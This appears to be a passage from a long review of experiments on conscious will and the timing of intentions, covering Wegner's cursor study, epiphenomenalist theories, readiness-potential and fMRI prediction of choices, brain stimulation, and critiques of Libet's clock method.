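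The students may also have helped to move the cursor. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether the words alone drew the cursor towards the toys when the partner was not steering, and found that they did not. On average the students stopped 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named, and 7.83 centimetres from it when the word was for something not in the picture. But in interviews afterwards, students often said that they had looked for the toys they heard named. A student looking for the swan may well have gone along with the partner once the cursor started moving towards it. The check could not detect this, because it used only trials where the partner was not steering.

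Students gave average ratings of 56 for stops they were free to make and 52 for forced ones, so they claimed about half the intention in both cases. This may reflect a reasonable guess about who was responsible for a shared action more than a vivid feeling of having willed it.

Even if the students were completely mistaken, it would not follow that people usually are. A ventriloquist can make us hear a voice coming from a dummy because we partly judge where a voice comes from by watching for a moving mouth. The trick exploits this cue, but it does not show that voices never come from the mouths we see moving. Likewise, people may infer that their thoughts cause their actions and usually be right, since outside the laboratory another person is seldom secretly producing the movement.

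Wegner and Wheatley partly accept this. They say the experience of will can indicate, though not conclusively, that the mind is causing an action. But they also say that the real causes of behaviour are never present in consciousness, a much stronger claim that "I Spy" did not test. Wegner later summarised the view by calling conscious will an indication that "we think we have caused an action". This describes the feeling of will. The thought that comes before the act is separate from that feeling, and could still cause the act even if the feeling is an inference.

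### What awareness might do afterwards

Other writers have argued that awareness in general, not only the feeling of will, comes after the brain's work. They disagree about how much this leaves for awareness to do.

In an influential 1991 article, *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?*, the psychologist Max Velmans pointed out that we might call a mental process conscious because the person is aware of the process itself, because the person is aware only of its results, or because awareness affects how the process runs. He thought that psychologists often assumed awareness had an effect when they had shown only that it was present. When we speak, for example, we are not aware of how we assemble the sentence, and we often learn our exact words by saying them.

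Velmans denied that consciousness is an extra step in the brain's processing, but he did not think this made it epiphenomenal. He held that a scientist looking at the brain from outside can explain behaviour without mentioning experience, while the person can correctly explain the same behaviour by saying how things felt. He thought both accounts describe the same events from different points of view. If so, awareness can matter without adding anything to the brain's activity. Critics can reasonably ask why the person's account counts as causal, which leads back to the dispute between physicalists and epiphenomenalists about whether experiences are physical.

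Oakley and Halligan (2017), in *Chasing the Rainbow*, deny more than Velmans does. In their model, unconscious brain systems do all the perceiving, deciding and moving. They also select some of the results and put them into a running "personal narrative" of thoughts, feelings and intentions. The narrative places an intention to move close to the movement, which gives the person a sense of being in control. Awareness merely accompanies the narrative. Oakley and Halligan compare it to a rainbow, which sunlight and raindrops produce but which does not affect the weather. They call themselves epiphenomenalists and accept that awareness does not cause even their own remarks about it.

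However, Oakley and Halligan do attribute effects to the narrative. The brain can store it in memory, where it guides later action, and people can share it with others, who then have a better idea of what to expect from them. They think this sharing gave our ancestors an evolutionary advantage. In a commentary on the model, Clapson (2018) identifies the narrative as the new part, since the writer Lancelot Law Whyte had already proposed in 1960 that everything people think and do has unconscious origins.

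There is some evidence that the accounts people give afterwards can shape what they do next. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg, working with Johansson, Hall and others, reported an experiment in which 140 people answered questions about politics. The researchers secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position, and the participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, the participants' answers to the same questions had shifted towards the false ones. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the false answers. These arguments were confabulations, since nobody had held those views for those reasons, but making them up still seems to have changed people's opinions.

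The personal narrative, Oakley and Halligan's term for what most people would call the contents of consciousness, is hard to dismiss as a by-product. If an intention becomes part of the narrative, and the person then remembers it, reports it and plans around it, the intention has effects in the way a supporter of access consciousness would expect. Only the bare experience is left without effects. That view is epiphenomenalism about experience, and Oakley and Halligan's evidence from brain damage cannot establish it.

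*Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* sets out that evidence again, including cases of blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their surroundings, yet they can point to objects there more accurately than chance. As with Huxley's frog, this shows only that some actions do not need awareness.

They also quote the children's author Enid Blyton, who said that she sat at her typewriter and waited until the first sentence came straight into her mind, and that a character sometimes made a joke so good she could not believe she had thought of it. Blyton clearly did not compose her sentences in deliberate, conscious steps. But she knew what she had just typed, and her next sentence had to follow from it. Her awareness of one sentence could have influenced the next even if it had no part in producing the first.

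Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, propose that consciousness evolved as part of episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events and recombine them to imagine new ones. On this theory, the brain perceives, decides and acts unconsciously, and a moment later we experience a memory of what it did.

Much of their evidence comes from illusions in which later events change how people experience earlier ones. If someone taps you quickly five times on the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder, it feels as though a small rabbit is hopping up your arm. You feel some of the taps between your wrist and elbow, where nobody touched you. The brain cannot have put them there until the taps near the elbow had arrived, so the experience must have formed later than it seemed to. People who see a red disc for 40 milliseconds and then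 a green one in the same place for another 40 report a single yellow disc.

Budson and colleagues base their account of decisions partly on a 1963 experiment by W. Grey Walter, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in 1991. Patients with electrodes in their motor cortex pressed a button to move through a series of slides. The button was a dummy, and signals from the electrodes advanced the projector. The patients said the slide changed just as they were "about to" press the button, but before they had decided to. Budson and colleagues consider this one of the most convincing examples of a conscious decision coming after the brain has acted. But Mele's distinction between urges and decisions applies here too, since patients who felt "about to" press the button may already have been aware of an urge.

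Budson and colleagues accept that awareness may be epiphenomenal in quick, automatic actions, such as crossing the street after hearing a dog bark. But they think it plays a causal role in forming the memory of the dog, and in later using that memory to imagine what might happen and plan a different response.

Their argument from timing works best for very fast actions. A professional baseball player has about 125 milliseconds after the pitch to decide whether to swing, which is too little for a conscious decision if awareness takes half a second. The same delay hardly matters to someone who spends ten seconds wondering whether to cross the road. Late awareness could also help start an action. *Mental causation: an evolutionary perspective* (2024) describes an animal whose conscious motivation to approach or avoid something lags slightly behind events. The motivation reflects an earlier moment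 but can still contribute to what the animal does now.

Amnesia raises a different difficulty. *Memory and Consciousness*, a commentary on the theory, points out that people who can no longer form new episodic memories are still conscious. Budson and colleagues agree, and they count very brief forms of memory as part of the same system, including the kind that holds a sound for a few seconds. This protects the theory but makes it harder to test, since almost any experience a person can report must involve some brief storage in the brain.

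Budson restated the theory in 2026 with the neuroscientist Hinze Hogendoorn and the psychologist Donna Rose Addis. According to Boston University's *Researchers Explain the Neural Mechanisms That Enable Conscious Experience* (2026), they propose that unconscious processes build a constantly revised estimate of the past, present and future, which the person then consciously remembers. They argue that the same brain networks support remembering the past, experiencing the present and imagining the future. They combined existing theories and did not report a new experiment on decisions. They still give consciousness a practical purpose, which is to use past information to understand the present and plan ahead.

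## Predicting and inducing intentions from brain activity, 1999 to 2013

If people become aware of a decision only after the brain has made it, researchers should be able to predict a person's choice from brain activity before that person is aware of it. The readiness potential (RP) does little to test this. Libet's students moved the same hand every time, so the activity before a movement could have been preparation for that movement or just growing alertness. From 1999 onwards, researchers gave people two movements to choose between and looked for brain activity that differed with the choice. Brain surgery also allowed them to record from small groups of cells and to produce intentions with an electric current.

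### Which hand will move

The early part of the RP is about equally strong on both sides of the head. In roughly the last half-second it becomes stronger over the side of the brain that controls the moving hand, and this extra activity is the lateralised readiness potential (LRP). To isolate it, researchers subtract the signal on one side of the head from the signal on the other, separately for left-hand and right-hand movements, and then subtract one result from the other. This cancels out activity that is equal on both sides, or stronger on one side whichever hand moves, and leaves the activity that depends on the hand. Haggard and Libet (2001) explain in *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity* that the brain must have selected a particular movement by the time the LRP begins.

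In 1999 the psychologists Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer used Libet's clock to compare the RP and the LRP as possible causes of awareness. Eight people pressed a key with the left or right index finger and reported when they "first began to prepare the movement". Sometimes the experimenters fixed the hand in advance, and sometimes participants chose it on each trial. The average W time was almost the same in both conditions, at 355 ms before the press with a fixed hand and 353 ms with a free choice. If people became aware of an intention before their brains had selected a hand, having to choose should have made W earlier. Haggard and Eimer therefore suspected that awareness follows the selection, although their reasoning assumes that the brain finishes one stage before it starts the next.

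Their main test used John Stuart Mill's principle that when a cause varies, its effect should vary too. If the RP causes awareness, movements with an earlier RP should have earlier awareness. Neither potential shows up clearly in a single trial, so Haggard and Eimer split each person's trials by W time instead, and averaged the brain activity separately for the half with earlier W times and the half with later ones.

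The LRP began 193 ms sooner in the trials with earlier awareness. The RP showed no such pattern. Haggard and Eimer concluded that the RP could not cause awareness but the LRP might. Their conclusion about the RP was too strong, because failing to find a difference among eight people is weak evidence that none exists. They also compared only the size of the RP, not its onset, because it was already under way when their recordings started, 2.6 seconds before the press.

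In *Barking up the wrong free* (2013), Schlegel, Alexander, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same instructions and obtained usable data from 20 people. This time the LRP began slightly later in the trials with earlier awareness, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

| Experiment | Half of the trials | Average W time | Average LRP onset |
|---|---|---|---|
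| Haggard and Eimer | Earlier W | −530 ms | −906 ms |
| Haggard and Eimer | Later W | −179 ms | −713 ms |
| Schlegel and colleagues | Earlier W | −307 ms | −719 ms |
| Schlegel and colleagues | Later W | −86 ms | −851 ms |

Two other ways of defining the LRP's onset gave no reliable difference either. Schlegel and colleagues also noticed that the 1999 result depended on two of the eight participants. If either had been excluded, the result would not have reached statistical significance.

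The larger experiment deserves more weight, but it does not show that awareness and the LRP are unrelated. If W reports are noisy or arbitrary, they would hide a real connection, as Schlegel and colleagues accept. The onset of the LRP is also hard to measure. Haggard and Eimer fitted a curve to the data. A more conventional method, which defines the onset as the point where the signal rises clearly above the background noise, put it 377 ms later on average. Adding 377 ms to Haggard and Eimer's figures moves the LRP to −529 ms in the trials with earlier awareness, where W was −530 ms. The gap between the brain's selection of a hand and the person's awareness then disappears in half of the trials and shrinks to 157 ms in the rest.

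Even a reliable link would have shown only what causes awareness, not whether awareness then does anything to the movement.

### Patterns in a brain scan

Critics can always object that a gap of a few hundred milliseconds arises because people misjudge when they became aware. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues reported a gap too long for such errors to explain, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds.

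Participants lay in the scanner watching a letter that changed twice a second. They were to relax and, when they felt the urge, choose the left or right button and press it at once. They also had to remember which letter was on the screen when they consciously made the choice, then pick it from a short list. On average they pressed a button about 22 seconds into each trial, and nearly 90% of the time they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

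The researchers tested 36 people beforehand, scanned 14 who pressed the two buttons equally often without prompting, and analysed the results from 12. They did not ask anyone to balance their presses, because keeping count would have encouraged planning.

To look for early signs of the choice, they trained a pattern classifier, a computer program that learns to sort examples into groups. The procedure went as follows:

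1. Take a small ball of brain tissue and a fixed moment, such as eight seconds before the decision.
2. For each of ten five-minute scanning runs, estimate the typical pattern of activity in that ball before left presses, and the typical pattern before right presses.
3. Give the classifier the patterns from nine runs, labelled "left" or "right", so that it can find the differences that best separate them.
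4. Ask it to label the two patterns from the tenth run, which it has not seen.
5. Repeat this until each run has served once as the test, and then move on to another ball of tissue or another moment.

Testing on an unseen run matters because a classifier can always find some difference between two sets of noisy patterns, but only a difference that recurs will help it classify new patterns. If the tissue contains no information about the choice, the classifier will be right about half the time in that run.

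Two regions contained such information before the reported decision: the frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead, and an area around the precuneus, near the midline towards the back of the brain. Accuracy was only about 60 per cent, but it was above chance as early as seven seconds beforehand. Because blood flow lags behind brain activity, the activity itself could have come up to ten seconds before the decision. Neither region became more active overall, and the information lay entirely in the fine pattern of activity. A separate analysis predicted *when* people would decide, up to five seconds ahead, mainly from the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps prepare movements.

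A gap of several seconds is too long to be plausibly explained by a mistake about a letter. Soon and colleagues also had some evidence that participants weren't choosing early and then waiting to press. In a second experiment, people chose a hand when told to and held the choice in mind until a later signal, and the SMA reflected the choice while they waited. In the main experiment, the motor cortex showed no sign of the choice until around the time of the press. This makes an early, settled decision unlikely, though a faint preference might not show up in motor areas.

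Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the task with a more powerful scanner aimed at the frontopolar cortex. In questionnaires, participants described their decisions as spontaneous. The predictive patterns grew more stable as the decision approached. This fits a preference that develops over several seconds better than a choice made at the start and then stored, which might be expected to produce a stable pattern throughout.

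In 2013, Soon's group extended the method to a choice between adding and subtracting numbers. Accuracy was again around 60 per cent, so the earlier result was not limited to choosing which hand to use.

### Sixty right out of a hundred

Suppose that a classifier predicts 100 button presses with 60 per cent accuracy. Guessing by coin toss would get about 50 right, so using the brain activity gives about 10 more correct predictions, but 40 are still wrong. Coin tosses would get 60 or more right only about 3 per cent of the time. The result would therefore be fairly good evidence of some connection between the activity and the choice, especially if it recurred in several people, but not of a strong one.

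The classifier in the 2008 experiment labelled patterns that combined several presses, rather than predicting individual presses. Each of the ten runs supplied two patterns, so the classifier made 20 predictions per person for any one brain location and moment. An accuracy of 60 per cent means 12 correct, compared with the 10 expected by chance. A run contained roughly ten presses, and combining several presses reduces the noise, so a program may be able to tell the combined patterns apart even if it could barely predict a single press.

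Very different processes could produce the same 60 correct predictions out of 100. The brain might settle 20 of the choices in advance, in a way the classifier reads perfectly, and leave the other 80 open. The classifier would then predict those 20 correctly and half of the rest by chance, for a total of 60. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* suggests something similar, that perhaps a fifth of the participants formed plans without realising it, despite their instructions. Or the brain might lean slightly one way before every press without settling any choice in advance. Or it might settle every choice ten seconds ahead, with the scanner too crude to show it. We can't tell which of these is true from the accuracy figure alone.

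Leaning toward an option differs from deciding on it because later events can still change the outcome. If a café serves two lunches and a regular customer seldom has the same one two days running, a waiter might guess the day's order correctly about 65 per cent of the time before the customer arrives. But the customer may still choose yesterday's soup again because it smells good. The choice would already have been made only if the earlier state settled it, so that nothing the customer noticed or thought at the table would normally make a difference.

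In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) tried to predict each choice in the button-pressing and arithmetic experiments from the one before, without using brain data. Their predictions were correct 64 per cent of the time for the buttons and 62 per cent for the arithmetic. Participants tended to switch, and 11 of the 12 button-pressers switched more often than they repeated a choice. The 2008 article had treated the choices as random because long sequences of the same button were about as common as chance would predict, but this was a less sensitive test.

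The 64 per cent refers to single presses and the scan results to patterns from whole runs, so we cannot conclude that the previous press predicts a choice better than a brain scan does. However, the early brain activity might partly reflect the previous choice, which people then tended to avoid repeating. Soon and colleagues had checked for leftover signals from the previous trial. They found that the predictive information increased as more time passed since that trial, and that the scans contained no trace of a choice once the next trial had begun. These findings make a lingering blood response unlikely, but it is less clear that they rule out a memory of the last press that becomes active again when the person is about to choose. Allefeld and colleagues thought there were arguments on both sides and planned to test the matter by reanalysing the scans.

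In a 2008 press release on idw, a German science news service, Soon's team said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these areas have prepared.

Even perfect prediction would not show that conscious decisions have no effect. Someone who sees a letter go into a postbox can predict that it will arrive, but a postman still has to deliver it. Early brain activity might likewise lead to a conscious decision, which then causes the button press.

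### Recording from small groups of cells

Scans are slow, and the RP appears only in averages over many movements. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, avoided both problems by recording from inside the brain. Their 12 participants had severe epilepsy and already had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. They watched Libet's clock, pressed a key when they felt the urge, and then moved the clock hand back to where it had been when they first felt it. On average, W came 193 ms before the press.

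The electrodes recorded 1,019 units. The article usually calls them neurons, but only 323 were single cells, and the rest were small groups whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of 760 units in the middle part of the frontal lobes, which includes the SMA, 128 (17 per cent) changed their firing rate in the last 400 ms before W, compared with a baseline period 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before W. Only 8 per cent of units in the temporal lobes did so. Some of the units that changed fired faster, and others fired more slowly. One neuron just in front of the main SMA went from about 4 impulses a second to 12, starting some 700 ms before W.

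In the best-known result, a classifier using 256 units from the SMA was more than 80 per cent accurate 700 ms before W, where chance was again 50 per cent. Its task was to tell whether a short stretch of activity came from that moment or from the baseline. Every stretch came from a trial in which the patient went on to press the key, so the test does not measure how often similar activity occurs without a key press. We would need to know that before using the classifier to predict decisions as they happen.

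The 256 units also came from different patients, and the researchers combined them as if they had all been active in one brain. In one session where they recorded 37 units together, accuracy was 73 per cent half a second before W. This figure is less striking but arguably more important, because it concerns single movements in one person. It also avoids the problem with Libet's averages, since the change before W was often detectable in an individual trial.

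Three patients could also choose which hand to use. The classifier predicted the hand well above chance from their 83 units, so at least some of the early activity was specific to the coming movement.

These findings depend on aligning the recordings at W, which is known only from the patient's report. Suppose a neuron switches on at exactly the moment of awareness, but patients report that moment up to 300 ms too early or too late. When the report is 300 ms late, the neuron seems to have started 300 ms before awareness. Averaged over many trials, its firing will appear to climb gradually from 300 ms before W, even though it never began before the person was aware. *What Does Neuroscience Research Tell Us about Human Consciousness* (Zhong, 2016) describes a similar "smearing artifact" that critics had found in averages of the RP. When Fried and colleagues examined single trials, they found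 both gradual and abrupt changes, so smearing may explain some of the climb in their averages.

They tested how errors in the reported times would affect the results by adding random errors to those times. Errors of less than 200 ms made little difference to the number of neurons that seemed to respond, but errors of several hundred milliseconds reduced it. They took this as a rough limit on how inaccurate the reports could be.

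But the test shows only that the neurons changed at a fairly consistent time relative to the reports. Patients nearly always placed W shortly before the key press, so neurons preparing the press would line up well with W regardless of what the patients had been aware of. The onset of the neural changes correlated about equally well with W (0.48 on average) and with the press (0.49). The recordings could have looked the same even if patients had felt the urge half a second earlier than they reported.

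### Intentions without movement

Recordings can show that brain activity and awareness occur together, but stimulating the brain gives better evidence that one causes the other. In an earlier study led by Fried, published in 1991, surgeons applied current to the frontal lobes of epilepsy patients. According to Haggard and Libet, a weak current at some sites made patients feel an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger one typically made the same part move. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* infers that the urge is part of the real preparation for an action, whereas Wegner's theory treats it as a delayed display of a decision made elsewhere. The inference is natural but uncertain, because a current affects many cells at once, and neighbouring cells might produce the urge and the movement separately.

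Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. A current in the lower parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move. On the right side of the brain, it produced a desire to move the left hand, arm or foot, and on the left side, a desire to move the lips or speak. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved or spoken, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. A current in the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' limbs and mouths move, but they firmly denied having moved.

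The patients described the parietal feeling in words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to", according to National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*. These words sound closer to an intention than to a twitch or an itch. However, the British Psychological Society reports that only three patients received parietal stimulation and four received premotor stimulation, so the contrast is between very small groups of different people.

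One explanation is that the parietal cortex predicts what a movement will feel like. A strong enough prediction could pass for the movement itself, which would explain why patients thought they had moved when they hadn't. In a later study of awake patients, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, stimulating the premotor cortex stopped a deliberate hand movement, and the patients did not realise that the hand had stopped. Stimulating an area that handles touch also stopped the hand, but did not have this dramatic effect on awareness.

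These experiments show that the brain can produce a felt intention without a movement, and a movement without awareness of moving. The systems responsible must be at least partly separate, as Wegner's theory requires, but they could still work together in ordinary life. Similarly, a doctor can make a leg kick by stimulating a nerve in the thigh, but this doesn't show that ordinary kicking happens without the brain. The premotor patients also aren't examples of people acting on an unconscious intention, because the current moved their limbs and they may have had no intention at all.

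The parietal result does not count against Descartes's view that the mind is not physical, although National Geographic presents it as a challenge to that view. Dualists like Descartes have always accepted that the body affects the mind, as when a burn causes pain, and they can say the same about a current that causes a desire. The result does not count against epiphenomenalism about experience either, because epiphenomenalists expect brain events to cause feelings of intention.

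Desmurget's team artificially produced a feeling of wanting to move in patients undergoing brain surgery, but the patients stayed still. This is weak evidence for epiphenomenalism about conscious intention because, as Mele pointed out, an urge is not yet a decision. The patients also had an excellent reason not to move during surgery. Removing the feeling of intention from a normal action would have been a more telling test.

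## Whether the moment of intention can be measured, 1992 to 2026

Much of the timing evidence depends on W, the reported time of wanting to move. There is no independent record of when a person felt the urge, so researchers have tested W indirectly. Some change a detail that should not affect the urge and see whether W shifts. Others do without clock reports and interrupt people before they act.

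### An experience without an exact beginning

In 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that there may be no exact moment when an urge becomes conscious. Libet had assumed that there was one and that the only difficulty was finding it. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought this made sense only if the brain had a single place where everything arrived to be experienced, like a stage in front of an audience. No such place is known. Many parts of the brain handle information about an urge, and they receive it at different times.

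In "Time and the Observer" (1992), Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne compared asking when a person becomes conscious of an intention with asking when the British Empire learned that its War of 1812 with the United States was over. Diplomats signed a peace treaty in Ghent in December 1814, but British troops who had not heard about it attacked New Orleans two weeks later. We can say when the news reached London and when it reached the army. Once we know all those dates, there is no further fact about when the Empire itself found out.

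In the illusion of a rabbit hopping up the arm, later taps change where earlier ones seem to have been. The brain may wait for the later taps before producing any experience, or people may first feel the early taps at the wrist and the later taps then alter their memory of it. People would sincerely report the same thing either way. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that nothing could distinguish the two accounts, even in principle, and that there was no real difference between them.

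The last step is the controversial one, because our being unable to find out which account is true does not obviously mean that neither is. Even if Dennett and Kinsbourne were right, they denied exact times only over intervals of up to perhaps half a second. An experience can still clearly come before or after an event five seconds away. Their argument therefore threatens the gap of about a third of a second that Libet found between the readiness potential (RP) and W, but not the gap of several seconds in brain-scanning experiments.

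They also distinguished when the brain makes a judgement from the time the judgement is about. Someone writing in a diary at midnight can correctly record that lunch was at one. Similarly, the brain could judge what the clock showed at the time of the urge well after the movement, and still be right. A late judgement is a problem only if the brain bases it on the wrong evidence.

### Reading a moving clock

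People had trouble timing events against a moving object long before Libet. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because his times for stars crossing a line in the telescope differed from those of the Astronomer Royal. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later showed that even well-trained observers differ consistently from one another. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt turned the problem into a laboratory task with a rotating pointer, which Libet adapted about a century later.

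Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, review what researchers have learned about this task. They treat a reported time as the sum of three quantities:

reported time = actual time + delay before awareness + net effect of all other errors

The other errors have several sources. People tend to remember a moving object as slightly further along its path than it was. Where they are attending on the clock face also affects the position they report. The event itself may last a while, so one person may time the beginning of a key press and another the end.

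When the event is a beep, we know when it occurred and can calculate the total error. In one experiment that Han and colleagues describe, participants' average errors for a beep ranged from 40 ms too early to 33 ms too late. A single person's reports also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Differences between laboratories are larger, with an average error for a sound of 166 ms too early in one study and 95 ms too late in another.

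We know only the reported time of an urge. A W of −200 ms could come from an urge that began at −300 ms and was reported 100 ms too late, or from one that began at −100 ms and was reported 100 ms too early. Han and colleagues point out that Libet's correction from the skin pulses works only if people become aware of a pulse and an intention equally quickly. Becoming aware of the clock's position also takes time, and that delay may differ from the other two.

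Some results are hard to explain unless W depends partly on the clock. People report a W closer to the key press when the pointer moves faster or when the clock face has few markings. Lengthening the pointer or enlarging the clock makes no measurable difference. A faster pointer is much more likely to change where people think the pointer was than to delay their urges. In the experiment with the beeps, between 10 and 15 per cent of reported decision times came after the key press. A decision to press a key normally comes before the press, so at least some of these reports must be mistaken.

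Clock reports about inner events can still contain information. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues had people watch moving dots, decide which way most of them were going, and set a clock to the moment they decided. People reported earlier decisions when the direction was easier to see. The researchers could also predict how accurate the decisions would be, using a model of how evidence builds up in the brain that was fitted only to the reported times. That would be very surprising if the reports were arbitrary. But the dots give people evidence that leads to a decision, and Libet's task has nothing comparable.

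Han and colleagues raise a more general worry, similar to Dennett and Kinsbourne's. If an urge grows gradually over half a second, someone timing it with a clock still has to pick a single moment in that period, and the answer will look as precise as it would for an urge that began all at once.

### Changing W after the movement

If W records when an urge occurred, nothing that happens after the movement should affect it. Two teams tested this directly.

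In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution* (2007), Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham used a magnetic pulse to disturb the presupplementary motor area, a region at the front of the SMA, either immediately after a spontaneous movement or 200 ms later. The pulse made people report their intentions as earlier and their movements as later, by similar amounts at both delays. In control experiments, the effect disappeared when the pulse came much later or was applied to a different part of the brain.

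The pulse cannot have changed the time of the urge. It must have changed either a judgement the brain was still forming or a memory it had already formed, and Dennett and Kinsbourne thought nobody could tell these two possibilities apart. Either way, anyone who uses W is relying on a report that depends partly on brain activity after the act.

William Banks and Eve Isham obtained a similar result in 2009 without intervening in the brain. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, people pressed a button and, 5 to 60 ms later, heard a beep that seemed to mark the moment of the press. The longer the delay, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, the average reported time of decision came after the muscles had begun to respond. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 ms moved the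 reported time of decision 44 ms later.

Banks and Isham concluded that people work out when they decided from when they seem to have acted. The size of the video effect suggests a more moderate conclusion. If people had relied entirely on the video, delaying it by 120 ms should have moved W by 120 ms, but W moved by only 37 per cent of that. One simple explanation is that the brain averages several clues and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. The video would then account for a little over a third of the judgement, and the rest would come from clues that the researchers had not delayed, which could include the feeling of the finger moving and the urge to move it.

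People can infer *when* they had an experience without inferring *that* they had it. You might remember a phone call but work out that it was on Tuesday because you were putting the bins out. If the collection day had changed without your knowledge, you would get the date wrong, but the call would still have taken place. The delayed beeps are therefore good evidence against accepting W as accurate, but much weaker evidence that people invent their intentions after acting.

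The same finding is a problem for Libet's argument. If people judge the time of an urge partly from the time of the movement, W will tend to be too close to the movement. Awareness may then have begun earlier than W, and the gap between the RP and awareness would be smaller than it looks.

Not every change to what people feel affects W. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) had 78 people hold a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds, which was meant to numb them, and then do Libet's task. The average W was −76 ms after cooling the hand that pressed the key, −67 ms after cooling the other hand, and −77 ms after putting the pressing hand in warm water. The data were about 17 times more likely if the three conditions had the same effect on W than if their effects differed.

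This does not conflict with Banks and Isham's result. People with a cold finger may feel the key less clearly, but they don't get false information about when it went down. Shum and colleagues tested a different idea, that signals from the body help to determine when people act. They note that the water may not have been cold enough, and that the effects of numbness and pain might have cancelled out. In all three conditions, W was much later than the roughly −200 ms Libet reported.

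### Intentional binding

When people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they usually judge the interval to be shorter than it was. Psychologists call this intentional binding. *The readiness potential reflects intentional binding* explains that researchers measure it in two parts. People report the key press as later when a tone follows it than when no tone follows. They also report the tone as earlier when they cause it than when it occurs on its own.

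*The time between intention and action affects the experience of action* (Vinding, Jensen and Overgaard, 2015) found that the effect was stronger when people waited between forming an intention and acting on it than when they acted at once. This suggests that an earlier decision can influence how an act feels, even though Libet's clock is meant to time only the last urge before a movement.

Many researchers have used binding to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions, because it seemed to occur with voluntary but not involuntary movements. That interpretation is now in doubt. Han and colleagues describe experiments that produced binding without any sense of agency. In one, people judged when a picture would appear after a lever press, and the effect was much the same when a machine pressed the lever as when they pressed a key themselves. Binding in that experiment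 seems to have depended on one event causing the other, not on a person intending it.

Binding also affects W, the time at which people report deciding to act. In *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026) had 25 people press a key while watching a clock in virtual reality. When a tone followed the press by 250 ms, people reported later times for both the press and their decision to press. The tone had nothing to do with the task, and everyone could hear that it came after the press. Unlike Banks and Isham's result, this one does not depend on deceiving people about when they acted.

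### Interrupting people before they act

In a probe experiment, a signal interrupts people at an unpredictable moment and they indicate whether they were about to move. They do not have to read a clock or remember when an urge began. Because the signal comes before the movement, they also cannot infer their answer from having moved.

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced a version of this method in 2008. People moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random. If they were preparing to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignored the tone.

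The researchers then counted how often a tone had come at each time before the movements people made. If, for example, people can tell they are preparing from 1.4 seconds before a movement but can no longer stop in the last 0.2 seconds, they will cancel whenever a tone falls between those times, leaving no movement to count. Tones will be common more than 1.4 seconds before movements, rare between 1.4 and 0.2 seconds, and common again in the last 0.2 seconds. The start of the period when tones are rare shows when people became able to detect their own preparation. Matsuhashi and Hallett put it at 1.42 seconds before the movement on average, more than a second earlier than Libet's W.

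This figure may be too early. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, point out that the method assumes people can check their own state instantly. If the check takes 300 ms, someone who begins to prepare a movement 200 ms after the tone may still cancel it, and the estimate will be 300 ms too early. The tone may also disrupt the process leading to the movement. If Matsuhashi and Hallett were right that people notice an intention earlier when prompted, their method and Libet's clock measure different things, so neither result refutes the other.

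In 2019, Elisa Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and interrupted them at random times to ask whether they had been preparing to move. An RP-like shift came before the interruption when people said they had been preparing, but not when they said they had not. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect RPs as they developed and to interrupt people when one was present or absent. People were more likely to report preparing when the computer had detected an RP. Both results suggested that the RP was closely connected with awareness of an intention.

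Gavenas and colleagues suspected a flaw in the 2019 experiment, where people who were already preparing to move had to answer by moving at once. Some may have been so close to moving that they would have pressed the key anyway. Their presses would have counted as "yes" answers, and a full-sized RP would have come before them regardless of what they had been aware of.

To separate these cases, Gavenas and colleagues told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they felt like it, but to stop if they heard a tone. A second after the tone, the researchers asked whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded. On average, students said yes after 27 per cent of the tones and no after 40 per cent, and were unsure after 9 per cent. After the remaining 24 per cent, they pressed the key despite the instruction. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only presses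 that came within 200 ms of the tone, when it was probably too late to stop.

The presses that students could not stop followed a clear RP. But when they did stop, brain activity before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" answers. The data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When the researchers added the unstoppable presses to the "yes" answers, an RP-like shift appeared, much as it had in 2019. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues also found no difference in their own later experiment, in which people answered with the hand they were not using for the main task.

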